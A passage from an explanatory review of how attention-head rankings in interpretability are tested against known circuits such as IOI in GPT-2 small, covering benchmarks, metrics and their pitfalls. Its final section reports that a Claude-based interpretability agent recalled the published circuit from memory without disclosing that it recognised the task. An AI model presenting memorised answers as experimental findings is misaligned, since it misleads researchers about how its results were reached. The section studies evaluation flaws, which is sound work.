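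In a model with eight layers, average stability fell from about 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth, then rose again toward the end. The dip in the middle layers was larger in deeper models and with longer prompts. Switching to AdamW, an optimiser that shrinks the weights slightly at each step, made the heads of deeper models more stable and hardly affected the quality of their predictions. The residual stream was more stable than the heads that write to it, which may help explain why runs with different heads make similar predictions.

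These figures are probably too high, because each head is scored on its best match among eight or more candidates. They also measure only where heads attend, and two heads with the same attention pattern can produce different outputs. Bali and colleagues compared each head's stability with the damage from ablating it. The correlations were small and noisy, but in later layers, ablating the unstable heads tended to do more damage.

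Two studies of small models report more encouraging results for causal scores. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) trained a particle-physics model with 16 heads from five seeds and found that the ranking by zero ablation was consistent across all five. In *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026), the top five heads in a model of modular arithmetic had high causal scores in five independent runs, with standard deviations below 0.05. Each model learned a single narrow task, which allows fewer alternative solutions than general text does.

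In some studies, the seeds vary the search for a circuit rather than the model's training. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) found highly consistent IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B across five seeds, which set the starting point of the search in one fixed model. The seeds in causal head gating work the same way. Nam and colleagues report that the distribution of scores was nearly identical across models, while the role of an individual head often changed from one fit to the next.

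Fine-tuning, which continues the training of an existing model, is another intermediate case. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) ablated every head in two Qwen2.5 models and in several fine-tuned versions of each. At least seven of the original model's top eight heads were in the top eight of every version. In the larger model, all five versions had the same eight. Each version inherited its heads from its original model, so the agreement doesn't show that a model trained from scratch would have the same top heads.

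Over longer training, a head's role can pass to another head. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) followed the IOI circuit through training in models of several sizes. Name movers appeared after similar amounts of training in each model, and the algorithm often stayed the same while the heads that carried it out changed. A ranking of heads made at one checkpoint can therefore be wrong at a later one, even if the description of the algorithm is still correct.

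## How is a ranking tested against heads known to matter?

A head can keep its place in a ranking across prompts, resamples and even training runs without contributing to the task. To check whether a scoring method picks the right heads, researchers need a case where those heads are already known, so they can see how high the method ranks them. The known heads come from three sources: circuits worked out by hand, models built or trained to contain a given circuit, and experiments that intervene on every head.

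### Circuits found by hand

The usual standard is the list of 26 heads that Wang and colleagues found for IOI in GPT-2 small. OpenAI trained this model on ordinary text, and its other 118 heads do many other things, so a scoring method has to pick out the IOI heads under realistic conditions. But producing such a list takes a long series of experiments, only a handful of tasks have one, and the IOI list itself has flaws.

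Studies don't always test rankings against the same list of heads. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 IOI heads instead of 26. A method that finds ten known heads has found 67% of the shorter list but 38% of the longer one, so results from different papers are comparable only if the lists match.

### Models built to contain a circuit

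Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a tool that turns a program into a transformer. The program is written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to what attention heads and MLP blocks can do. Tracr computes the weights directly from the program, without training, so the program determines what each head does.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that Tracr models differ greatly from trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and they never store several features in the same directions of the residual stream, whereas trained models seem to. A scoring method could therefore do well on Tracr models and fail on trained ones.

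InterpBench is a collection of 86 small models that Gupta and colleagues trained by gradient descent to contain known circuits. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr model, and for the last it is a simplified version of the IOI circuit. The training assigns each component of the known circuit to a component of the new model and then makes the two behave alike under intervention. Let $I(M, b, s, V)$ be the output of model $M$ on input $b$ when component $V$ takes the value it would have on another input $s$. The first training loss compares the known model $H$ with the new model $L$:

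$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(I(H, b, s, V),\; I(L, b, s, \Pi(V))\big)$$

Here $\Pi(V)$ is the component of $L$ assigned to $V$. This loss alone isn't enough, because it never touches the unassigned components. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$ and the new model adds up the outputs of three components. The assigned one computes $3x+2$, and the other two compute $x$ and $-x$. The model's answers are correct and the first loss is zero, but changing either of the two extra components alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore add a strictness loss, which penalises any change in the output when an unassigned component $U$ takes its value from another input:

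$$\sum_{b,s} \text{Loss}\big(y_b,\; I(L, b, s, U)\big)$$

Here $y_b$ is the correct output for $b$. A third loss trains the model to answer correctly without interventions. For the 16 main models, training continued until the outputs under intervention were correct on every validation input, for both assigned and unassigned components.

The resulting circuits are known only for certain interventions. Components outside the circuit don't affect the output under resample or mean ablation, but some do under zero ablation, because the strictness loss allows them to write a constant value, which zero ablation removes. A ranking by zero ablation could therefore be penalised for ranking these heads highly, even though zeroing them does change the output.

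The IOI model in the collection has six layers of four heads. It can show whether a method finds the right layers, but not whether it finds the right heads within them, because Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of the simplified circuit to an entire layer.

### Intervening on every head and every pair

A third approach is to define what it means for heads to matter and test every candidate. He, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this for IOI in GPT-2 small in *Same behavior, different mechanism*. They paired each prompt with a donor prompt that repeats the other name and so has the other answer. They replaced the outputs of a set of heads at the final token with those heads' outputs on the donor prompt, and counted the swap as a success if the model switched to the donor's answer.

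They tested all 144 heads and all 10,296 pairs on 2,048 pairs of prompts. No single head and no pair succeeded more than 90% of the time. They also tested every combination of the 14 heads with the largest individual effects, 16,384 in all, with these results:

| Maximum number of heads replaced | Highest success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2% |
| 2 | 46.6% |
| 3 | 90.5% |
| 4 | 98.2% |

Only one set of three among the 14 heads passed 90%, and it consists of the S-inhibition heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. None of them alone switches the answer more than 7.2% of the time, so a table of single heads would have suggested that no head matters much. The size of the smallest sufficient set also depends on the threshold, since no three of the 14 heads are enough at 95%.

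The name movers are missing from this set even though they write the answer, probably because S-inhibition heads redirect all the name movers at once, including the backups, while replacing a few name movers leaves the others producing the old answer. The duplicate-token and induction heads couldn't have appeared, because they act at the second "John" and He and colleagues replaced outputs only at the final token. The table is therefore exact but doesn't identify every head that takes part in the task. A ranking with an induction head near the top would score worse against this table but better against the hand-found list.

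The known heads of one model also can't serve as the standard for another. He and colleagues repeated the experiment on five models with the same architecture as GPT-2 small, trained from different random seeds. In each model, exactly one of the 10,296 pairs of heads was sufficient, and it was a different pair every time.

Exhaustive tables quickly become too large to compute as the sets grow. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads and about 17 million sets of four. For seven larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters, He and colleagues instead used a search to propose sets of heads, then tested them on fresh prompts until the evidence was strong enough to limit the risk of a false claim to 5%. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims that some set of a given size was sufficient. Ruling out every pair in a model with 336 to 576 heads took about 110,000 to 330,000 interventions.

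If a researcher measures many sets of heads on one batch of prompts and accepts any that pass the threshold, a set may pass by luck, and this becomes more likely as more sets are tried. He and colleagues tested this approach with the threshold half a percentage point above the best set's true success rate, so no set should have passed. At least one set passed 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

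### Measuring how well a ranking finds the known heads

Let $T$ be the set of known heads and $D$ the set of all other heads. Precision at $k$ is the share of the top $k$ heads that are known, and recall at $k$ is the share of the known heads that are in the top $k$:

$$P@k = \frac{|T \cap \text{top } k|}{k}, \qquad R@k = \frac{|T \cap \text{top } k|}{|T|}$$

Both have ceilings that depend on $k$. With 26 known heads, even a perfect ranking has a recall of only 38% at $k=10$, and its precision at $k=50$ is only 52%.

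Two other measures summarise the whole ranking. The first is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of known heads found against the share of other heads wrongly included, as the cutoff moves down the ranking. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen known head has a higher score than a randomly chosen other head, with a tie counting as half:

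$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|T||D|}\sum_{t \in T}\sum_{d \in D}\Big[\mathbb{1}\{s_t > s_d\} + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbb{1}\{s_t = s_d\}\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $s_d$ are the two heads' scores. A random ranking has an expected AUROC of 0.5, however many heads are known.

The second measure is average precision. It takes the precision at each position where a known head appears and averages over the known heads:

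$$\text{AP} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{k} P@k \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{the head at rank } k \text{ is known}\}$$

Suppose a ranking of five heads has the order T, D, T, D, T, where T is a head known to matter and D is any other head. The known heads are at ranks 1, 3 and 5, where the precision is 1, 2/3 and 3/5. The average of these three values is 0.756.

The average precision of 0.756 is high because most of the heads are known. It is barely better than chance, since the average over all ten possible orders of three T's and two D's is 0.728. The AUROC of the same ranking is exactly 0.5, because the known head comes first in three of the six possible pairs of one known head and one other head. For 26 known heads among 144, the expected average precision of a random order is about 0.21. Researchers often quote the share of known heads instead, here 0.18, which is close to the exact figure when the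 list is long.

Average precision also penalizes mistakes at the top of a ranking more than AUROC does. Suppose a ranking of GPT-2 small's heads starts with ten irrelevant heads, followed by all 26 known heads and then the rest. The AUROC is 0.92, because each known head still outranks 108 of the 118 irrelevant heads, but the average precision is only 0.52. A researcher who studied the top ten heads would find nothing relevant, so average precision better reflects how useful this ranking is for choosing heads to study.

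### Why ties need a rule

Average precision depends on the exact order of the heads, which tied scores don't fully determine. Suppose the first two heads in the example, T and D, have equal scores. If the software lists D first, the order becomes D, T, T, D, T. The precision at the known heads is then 1/2, 2/3 and 3/5, and the average precision falls from 0.756 to 0.589.

The problem grows with the number of ties, and consistency rates near 100% often tie. If 20 heads pass on every prompt and all ten known heads are among them, the average precision is 1 when the known heads come first within the tie and 0.33 when they come last. Other orderings give values in between, so a reported value means little without the rule used to break ties.

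A tie-breaking rule based on a head's position can also bias the result. Of the 26 listed IOI heads, 13 are in the last three layers, where they make up 36% of all heads. The other 13 are in the first nine layers, where they make up 12%. Breaking ties in favour of later layers would therefore tend to raise the average precision on IOI even if the score contained no information.

A neutral rule is to average the result over many random orders of the tied heads, which gives 0.672 in the five-head example. Reporting the best and worst cases as well shows how much the ties affect the result. Researchers don't need such a rule for AUROC if they compute it from the formula above, which counts each tie as half.

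### How rankings do on the IOI heads

In one of the most direct tests of this kind, Zhang and colleagues (*Beyond Patching*) ranked all 144 heads of GPT-2 small by their gradient spectral score, which has consistency built in, and compared the ranking with the list of 26 heads. They used 100 IOI prompts with five rewordings each. The average precision was 0.694, far above chance. Edge attribution patching (EAP) and its variants, which need corrupted prompts instead of rewordings, reached 0.86 to 0.89.

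EAP-IG and the spectral score both had a perfect first ten, so the gap arises lower in the ranking. The spectral score was better at finding the late heads. It ranked the three name movers at 2.3 on average and the four S-inhibition heads at 5.8, so these seven heads nearly filled the first seven places. EAP-IG's averages were 6.3 and 6.8. The spectral score fell behind between ranks 15 and 50, where the EAP methods recovered induction and duplicate-token heads that it missed. This may be because these heads detect the repeated name, and a corrupted prompt changes which name is repeated while a rewording doesn't.

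In another check, Zhang and colleagues selected heads without using the known ones. They compared scores and gradients across twelve tasks and picked the heads that seemed specific to IOI. Six of the seven are on the list of 26, and the seventh, 8.3, is in the same layer as two S-inhibition heads.

Seth and colleagues used their software library, CircuitKIT, to compare six algorithms on the same task and model. They took each algorithm's 15 highest-scoring components, which could be heads or MLP blocks, and counted how many were on their list of 15 known heads. Because both sets have 15 members, precision and recall are equal. Fifteen components chosen at random would include between one and two known heads on average.

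They also measured faithfulness, on a scale where 1 matches the full model's performance and 0 matches its performance on corrupted prompts. The patching version replaces the values of everything outside the selected circuit with values from the corrupted prompt, while the ablation version sets them to zero.

| Algorithm | Known heads in the top 15 | Recall | Faithfulness, patching | Faithfulness, ablation | Time in seconds |
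|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 9 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.88 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 60% | 1.00 | 0.70 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | 10 | 67% | 1.00 | 0.22 | 140 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 33% | 0.49 | 0.71 | 63 |
| ACDC | 2 | 13% | 0.21 | 0.04 | 3,322 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0% | 0.89 | 1.00 | 25 |

EAP-GP is a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path between the two prompts to the model. IBCircuit learns a mask over the components. CD-T splits each activation into a relevant and an irrelevant part and tracks the relevant part through the model.

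CD-T's circuit is highly faithful, but its top 15 components are twelve MLP blocks and three heads, none of which is on the list of known heads. MLP blocks don't count towards recall because the list contains only heads, even though the model can't do IOI without them. Recall also covers only the top 15, while faithfulness covers the whole selected circuit, which is larger, so CD-T's circuit may contain known heads further down. EAP-GP has the highest recall but low faithfulness under ablation. These results come from a single seed, so a difference of one head between the EAP methods means little.

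ACDC's low recall is due more to the test than to the algorithm. ACDC (automatic circuit discovery) starts from the full graph of connections and goes through them one at a time, removing each one if doing so changes the task measure by less than a set tolerance. The number of connections left varies, and Seth and colleagues had to convert them into a fixed number of components. The top 15 components included all twelve heads of layer 10. Six of those twelve are on Wang and colleagues' list of 26, so ACDC's precision measured against that list would have been at least 40%, three times the reported figure.

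### Earlier tests on hand-found circuits

ACDC was one of the first methods tested this way. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and measured how well it recovered several circuits found by hand and two Tracr circuits. On these few tasks, it did about as well as subnetwork probing, an older method that uses gradient descent to learn which components to keep.

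O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, tested a method that needs no ablations. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of attention heads, using prompts on which the model can do the task and similar prompts on which it can't. They converted each head's output into a whole-number code and scored the head by the codes that appeared only on the first kind of prompt. They reported higher precision and recall than earlier methods, including ACDC, on IOI and two other tasks whose circuits had already been found by hand, and a run took seconds instead of hours. The method can work with as few as five to ten examples, but counts over so few examples can produce many tied scores.

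### How rankings do on built models and exhaustive tables

Gupta and colleagues computed the AUROC for connections, not heads, on InterpBench's 16 main models. This time ACDC was clearly better than subnetwork probing, with a p-value of about 0.0004. A randomly drawn ACDC result is higher than a randomly drawn subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time. EAP-IG was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while plain EAP did poorly.

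Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP did badly because the models' gradients were very small, possibly because the models were trained to perfect scores. If so, EAP's failure is partly due to how they trained the models. They describe InterpBench as a worst case, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in these small models won't find it in large ones. EAP's results cast doubt on this, because it recovers the known IOI heads in GPT-2 small well.

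A method that succeeds on InterpBench may still fail on an ordinary language model. Each InterpBench model performs one task, and training has removed any influence from heads outside the circuit, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a method can separate the task's heads from heads that matter for other reasons.

Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, tested gradient rankings against an exhaustive sweep in larger models. They forced each head in turn to put 99% of its attention on a chosen kind of token, such as the noun a pronoun refers to, because translating a pronoun often requires information from an earlier sentence. They repeated this for every relevant relation between tokens. A combination of head and relation counted as known to matter if forcing it raised the model's accuracy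 by more than the 99% confidence interval of the unmodified model.

The quality of the gradient ranking depended heavily on the loss used to compute the gradients. In the 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM, the ordinary prediction loss gave an average precision of 0.005. A loss that compares the right word with the highest-scoring wrong word, and counts only the examples the model gets wrong, gave 0.536. Across the tested settings, this loss gave between 0.45 and 0.68.

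These figures are lower than the spectral score's 0.694 on IOI, but further above chance. In three of the settings, every combination that mattered ranked in the top 1%, so such combinations made up at most 1% of the total, and a random ranking would have scored about 0.01.

Maka and colleagues reported an average precision of 0.651 on IOI in EuroLLM with a similar loss. The top 3% of the ranking contained all 37 combinations that raised the logit difference by more than 0.60, so a researcher could have found them with about 3% of the interventions.

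This sweep identifies heads that would help if they attended more to a given token, rather than the heads that the model normally relies on. A head that already gives that token most of its attention has little room to improve, and Maka and colleagues found many heads with high attention and no gain.

### Testing a ranking without known heads

Most tasks have no list of known heads, but a researcher can still test a ranking by intervening on its top $K$ heads together and increasing $K$. Zhang and colleagues did this on twelve tasks in GPT-2 small. They replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from corrupted prompts and recorded how quickly the model's performance fell as $K$ grew. With the spectral score, performance fell at close to the same rate as with the EAP methods on nine tasks, including IOI, and more slowly on the other three. On those three, removing about 80% of the effect took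 20 to 40 heads with the spectral score and 5 to 15 with the EAP-IG methods.

For IOI, the spectral score compares better with the other methods on this test than on the test against known heads. Its curve is close to theirs, although its average precision against the known heads is 0.694 and theirs is at least 0.86. The curves may be close because replacing the late heads already changes the answer, so ranking the induction and duplicate-token heads highly adds little.

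MIB, a benchmark that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues published in 2025, works in the opposite direction. It keeps the top-scoring part of the model, ablates everything else, and measures faithfulness at a series of circuit sizes:

$$f(k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the task measure, $C_k$ is the circuit that keeps a share $k$ of the model, $M$ is the full model, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. MIB summarises the curve in two ways:

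$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rewards circuits that do the task well at small sizes, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) measures how far the circuit's performance is from the full model's, and lower is better. The two can favour different rankings, as in this invented example:

| Share of the model kept | Ranking A | Ranking B |
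|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| **CPR** | 0.89 | 1.11 |
| **CMD** | 0.11 | 0.21 |

If we join the points with straight lines, B has the better CPR and A has the better CMD. B's faithfulness exceeds 1 because its ranking puts the helpful heads before those that lower the right answer's score. In IOI, it would put the negative name movers near the bottom. This order is useful for finding the heads that produce the answer, but it misrepresents what the full model does.

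Faithfulness curves work for any task with a measurable outcome, and a ranking scores better on them for including important components that are missing from every list of known heads. But the curves test heads in groups, so an irrelevant head has almost no effect on the score except by taking a place that a useful head could have filled. If several sets of heads are each enough for the task, two rankings with few heads in common can have equally good curves.

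The curves also depend on the type of ablation. In the CircuitKIT comparison, EAP-GP's circuit scored 1.00 with corrupted values outside the circuit and 0.22 with zeros. With zeros, a head that merely keeps the model working can raise the curve as much as a name mover does.

A high score may also be only slightly better than chance. Seth and colleagues found an IOI circuit in Gemma-2-2B with a patching faithfulness of 1.00, but in their comparison it did only 1.2 times as well as random circuits of the same size. The ratio was 2.1 in GPT-2 small and 7.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, so circuits with the same faithfulness score can differ widely in how much they beat chance.

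Scores of this kind also become unreliable when the intact and fully ablated models perform about equally well, because the formula divides by the difference in their performance. Zhang and colleagues ran their version of the test on Pythia-160M with a task that involves choosing a larger number. The scores, which should run from 1 down to 0, rose above 1.5 or fell below −0.5 at some group sizes. Random rankings were just as unstable, so the curves for this task couldn't show which method was better.

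## How reliable are the known heads as a standard?

When researchers score a ranking against the list of 26 IOI heads, they count every high-scoring head outside the list as a mistake. One such head is 8.3, which Zhang and colleagues picked out as specific to IOI. Either the score is wrong about 8.3 or the list is missing a head. Comparing the ranking with the list can't show which, because the list is in doubt.

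### How complete the list is

Wang and colleagues tested for missing heads by removing the same set of heads $K$ from the circuit $C$ and from the full model $M$:

$$\text{incompleteness} = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

Here $F$ is the average logit difference. If the circuit contains everything the model uses, the two values should stay close whatever $K$ is. They stayed close when $K$ was a random set of heads or a whole class, such as the name movers. But when Wang and colleagues added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximise the gap between the two values, the gap reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's normal logit difference. The two networks differ in everything outside the circuit, namely the 118 unlisted heads and the listed heads at token positions the circuit leaves out. Some of these must therefore have large effects under some conditions.

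*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* measures the joint effect of the unlisted heads more directly. Replacing the outputs of all 118 with outputs from prompts about three unrelated names lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the 26 listed heads were disabled in the same way, replacing the other 118 raised it by 1.08. The paper concludes that the unlisted heads, as a group, help while the circuit is working and favour the wrong name when it isn't. This makes it plausible that the list omits some heads, but it doesn't show that 8.3 is one of them.

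The list also depends on cutoffs. After disabling the regular name movers, Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads with the largest direct effects as backup name movers. Only four closely resemble name movers. Two others attend equally to both names, and two copy the wrong name. To justify each listed head, they looked for a condition under which removing it changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the original value. A higher minimum would have given a shorter list.

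Performance alone would also have favoured a shorter list. A circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and some other heads, came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit came within 0.46. Wang and colleagues preferred the longer list because removing whole classes of heads easily showed that the shorter one was incomplete.

*Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) found that GPT-2 small has many more previous-token and induction heads than duplicate-token heads, and gave these labels to heads that are not on the IOI list. But the labels describe general behaviour, so a head can attend to the previous token everywhere and still have no effect on IOI.

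### What the 87% figure depends on

The main evidence for the circuit as a whole is that it keeps 87% of the model's logit difference when everything else is ablated. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show how much this figure depends on the method. They list six choices that a researcher has to make:

- how finely to divide the model
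- whether to ablate components or connections
- what replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

The seven earlier studies they reviewed used seven different combinations.

For IOI, the choice between ablating components and ablating connections matters most. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as heads joined by particular connections, but they tested it by ablating heads. In that test, a previous-token head can still send its output straight to a name mover, although the circuit has no such connection. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit, the median score rose well above 100%. The isolated circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does, so it must lack something that normally weakens that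 preference.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of heads | Much higher |
| Replace outputs with those from another prompt instead of a mean | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position, not just those outside the circuit | Lower |
| Compute the mean from more prompts | Higher |
| Use only prompts in which the repeated name comes first | Higher than when it comes second |
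| Compute a percentage for each prompt before averaging | Higher |

The last change, to the order of averaging and taking percentages, can have a large effect. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0. Averaging first gives 2.0 out of 2.25, or 89%. Taking percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues found that the percentages for the middle half of the prompts covered a range of up to 50 points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore differs from the model on many individual prompts, even though it matches the model on average.

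In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Conmy and colleagues ran the published circuit in their own set-up and got a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the model's 4.11.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues argue that a circuit defined by its connections should be tested by ablating connections. Other choices depend on what the researcher wants to explain. To pass a test with zero ablation, for example, a circuit must include the heads that signal that a name comes next, but it can omit them under mean ablation over similar sentences. The same high-scoring head can therefore be correct under zero ablation and a false positive under mean ablation.

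### Different circuits for the same task

Comparing a ranking with a list of known heads assumes there is one circuit to find. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched GPT-2 small for a small set of connections that can do IOI with every other connection set to zero, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set. The two searches found circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and both circuits preferred the right name on every prompt. They shared only 96 connections, although that is about twice the 46 that two random sets of the same sizes would share.

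Across 20 such searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit. The circuits still seem to share a small core, because 20 random sets of connections as small as these circuits would almost certainly have none in common, and the 11 connections alone gave more than 90% accuracy. Chen and colleagues, however, take the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

Chen and colleagues then reduced the core to three connections, which run from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from 10.7 to the output. With everything else set to zero, these three gave 86.7% accuracy. This is surprising, because 10.7 is a negative name mover and normally lowers the right answer's logit. It may succeed here because "John" occurs twice. With no input to its queries and keys, the head should attend equally to every position, so it would lower the logit of "John"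 about twice as much as that of "Mary".

The full model can do the task without this route. Removing any one of the route's three connections breaks the route, yet the model's accuracy stayed at 99.8% or higher. Removing two lowered accuracy to about 31%, but the loss of the route can't explain that drop, since removing one already breaks it. A circuit can therefore do the task in isolation even if the full model doesn't rely on it.

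Existing search methods also give different circuits for reasons unrelated to the task. ACDC goes through the heads of a layer in numerical order, although the numbering is arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order, the circuits had 353 connections on average. Across all runs, 174 connections appeared every time and 608 appeared at least once. With zero ablation, the circuits had 2,195 connections on average, but only 302 appeared in every run. Chen and colleagues tested EAP by changing only the names in the prompts. The resulting circuits overlapped less as the number of allowed connections increased.

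All these comparisons concern connections. A circuit with more than a thousand connections can involve most of the model's heads, so two circuits that share few connections may still share many heads. The number of alternatives also depends on the test. When He and colleagues tested every combination of 14 heads, only one set of three was sufficient. Chen and colleagues regard the circuits that these methods find as causally meaningful, but as examples of many possible circuits. If they are right, a method that finds a valid alternative will look inaccurate when compared with the published list.

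### Prompts on which the algorithm should fail

According to Wang and colleagues, the circuit discards the repeated name and outputs the remaining one. This method should fail when both names are repeated, for example when an extra sentence about Mary comes before the one in which John gives her something. On such prompts, the full model gave the wrong name the higher logit 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on normal prompts and 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. The model therefore uses repetition, but it still usually answers correctly when repetition alone doesn't distinguish the names.

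Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran the isolated circuit on prompts like these.

| Occurrences of "Mary" | Full model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit as a share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| 3 | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit does better than the model because of the ablation. In the published circuit, only the second "John" has a path into the duplicate-token heads. The test replaces input from other positions with averages, which removes the evidence that "Mary" is also repeated. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the isolated circuit, it attends mainly to "John", so the name movers avoid the wrong name. Nainani and colleagues call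 this "S2 Hacking", after the label for the second occurrence of the subject.

Nainani and colleagues repaired the circuit by adding connections from the repeated occurrences of "Mary". For two occurrences, adding 10 connections to the original 110 brought the logit difference down to 1.62, or 77% of the model's. For three occurrences, 20 more gave a similar result. The repairs needed no new heads, and all 26 original heads stayed in the circuit. On this evidence, the list of heads is more robust than the list of connections or the simple algorithm. But Nainani and colleagues started from the published circuit and used the same method as Wang and colleagues, so they could easily have missed the same heads.

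### How many heads count as known

Papers also differ in how many IOI heads they count. The published circuit has 26. *CircuitKIT* (Seth and colleagues, 2026) uses 15, from six classes that don't include the negative name movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) counts 18, leaving out the eight backup heads. Zhang and Wang treat the ranking by exact activation patching as correct, rather than using a list, and compare its top 10, 15, 20 or 26 heads with those of the estimate.

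A stricter patching standard gives far fewer heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) counts a head only if its effect is two standard deviations from the mean. This selects three to six helpful heads and one to three harmful ones, depending on the measure and on how the researchers corrupted the prompts. With token replacement as the corruption and logit difference as the measure, the helpful heads are 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 and 9.9, and the harmful ones are 10.7 and 11.10.

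A made-up ranking can illustrate how this affects precision. Its first ten heads are the three name movers, the four S-inhibition heads, and heads 5.5, 10.7 and 11.10, in any order.

| Standard | Number of known heads | Known heads in the top 10 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published list | 26 | 10 | 100% | 38% |
| Published list without backup heads | 18 | 10 | 100% | 56% |
| Published list without negative name movers | 24 | 8 | 80% | 33% |
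| Heads with large patching effects | 7 | 7 | 70% | 100% |
| Helpful heads with large patching effects | 5 | 5 | 50% | 100% |

The ranking never changes, but its precision falls from 100% to 50%. With only five known heads, no ranking could do better than 50% at this cutoff.

A standard based on patching also depends on the patching method and the corrupted prompt. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* compared rankings of GPT-2 small's heads from noising and denoising, using corrupted prompts with three unrelated names. Noising put all nine previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads in the top 26, while denoising put only 5.5 there. Denoising ranked the four backup heads that resemble name movers higher, between 4th and 12th, compared with between 15th and 128th under noising. When the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names, noising left all four induction heads out of the top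 26.

### Training and scale

A list of known heads describes one model at one point in its training. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* reports that head 4.6 in Pythia-160M began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped after about 30 billion. A researcher who used a list made at 10 billion tokens to test a ranking of the finished model's heads would wrongly expect head 4.6 to rank near the top.

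Other heads took over its role. To test whether the algorithm persisted through such changes, the study measured at each checkpoint how much of the effect at each step of the circuit came from the expected kinds of heads. The shares were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. This was true for models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although larger models tended to have larger circuits.

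The details still differ between models. Pythia-160M's circuit has no duplicate-token heads. Pythia also uses copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of words that appeared earlier. In GPT-2 small these heads make the right answer less likely, but in Pythia they help by lowering the logit of the repeated name. A researcher who applies the list of head types to a new model therefore has to check which heads belong to each type and whether that type helps or hurts.

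### Agents that already know the answer

Researchers have begun to let language models run interpretability experiments, and often judge these agents by whether they reproduce published circuits. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 the heads of several known circuits and asked it to work out what each head does. The agent could inspect attention patterns, patch activations and write new prompts. A second model, GPT-5, then compared the agent's explanations with the published ones. The agent's results looked competitive with the human analyses.

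But when Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it recited the classes of heads, with their layer and head numbers, mostly correctly. It included head 1.4, which isn't on the published list, and also listed the previous-token head 2.2 as a duplicate-token head. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude's prior knowledge would have been easy to miss, because it didn't mention during the experiments that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations didn't use the published terms.

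Haklay and colleagues tested whether the Claude agent used its experimental results by mixing them with randomly shuffled ones. Accuracy fell sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. Below that level, accuracy changed little, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or could still detect the pattern despite the noise.

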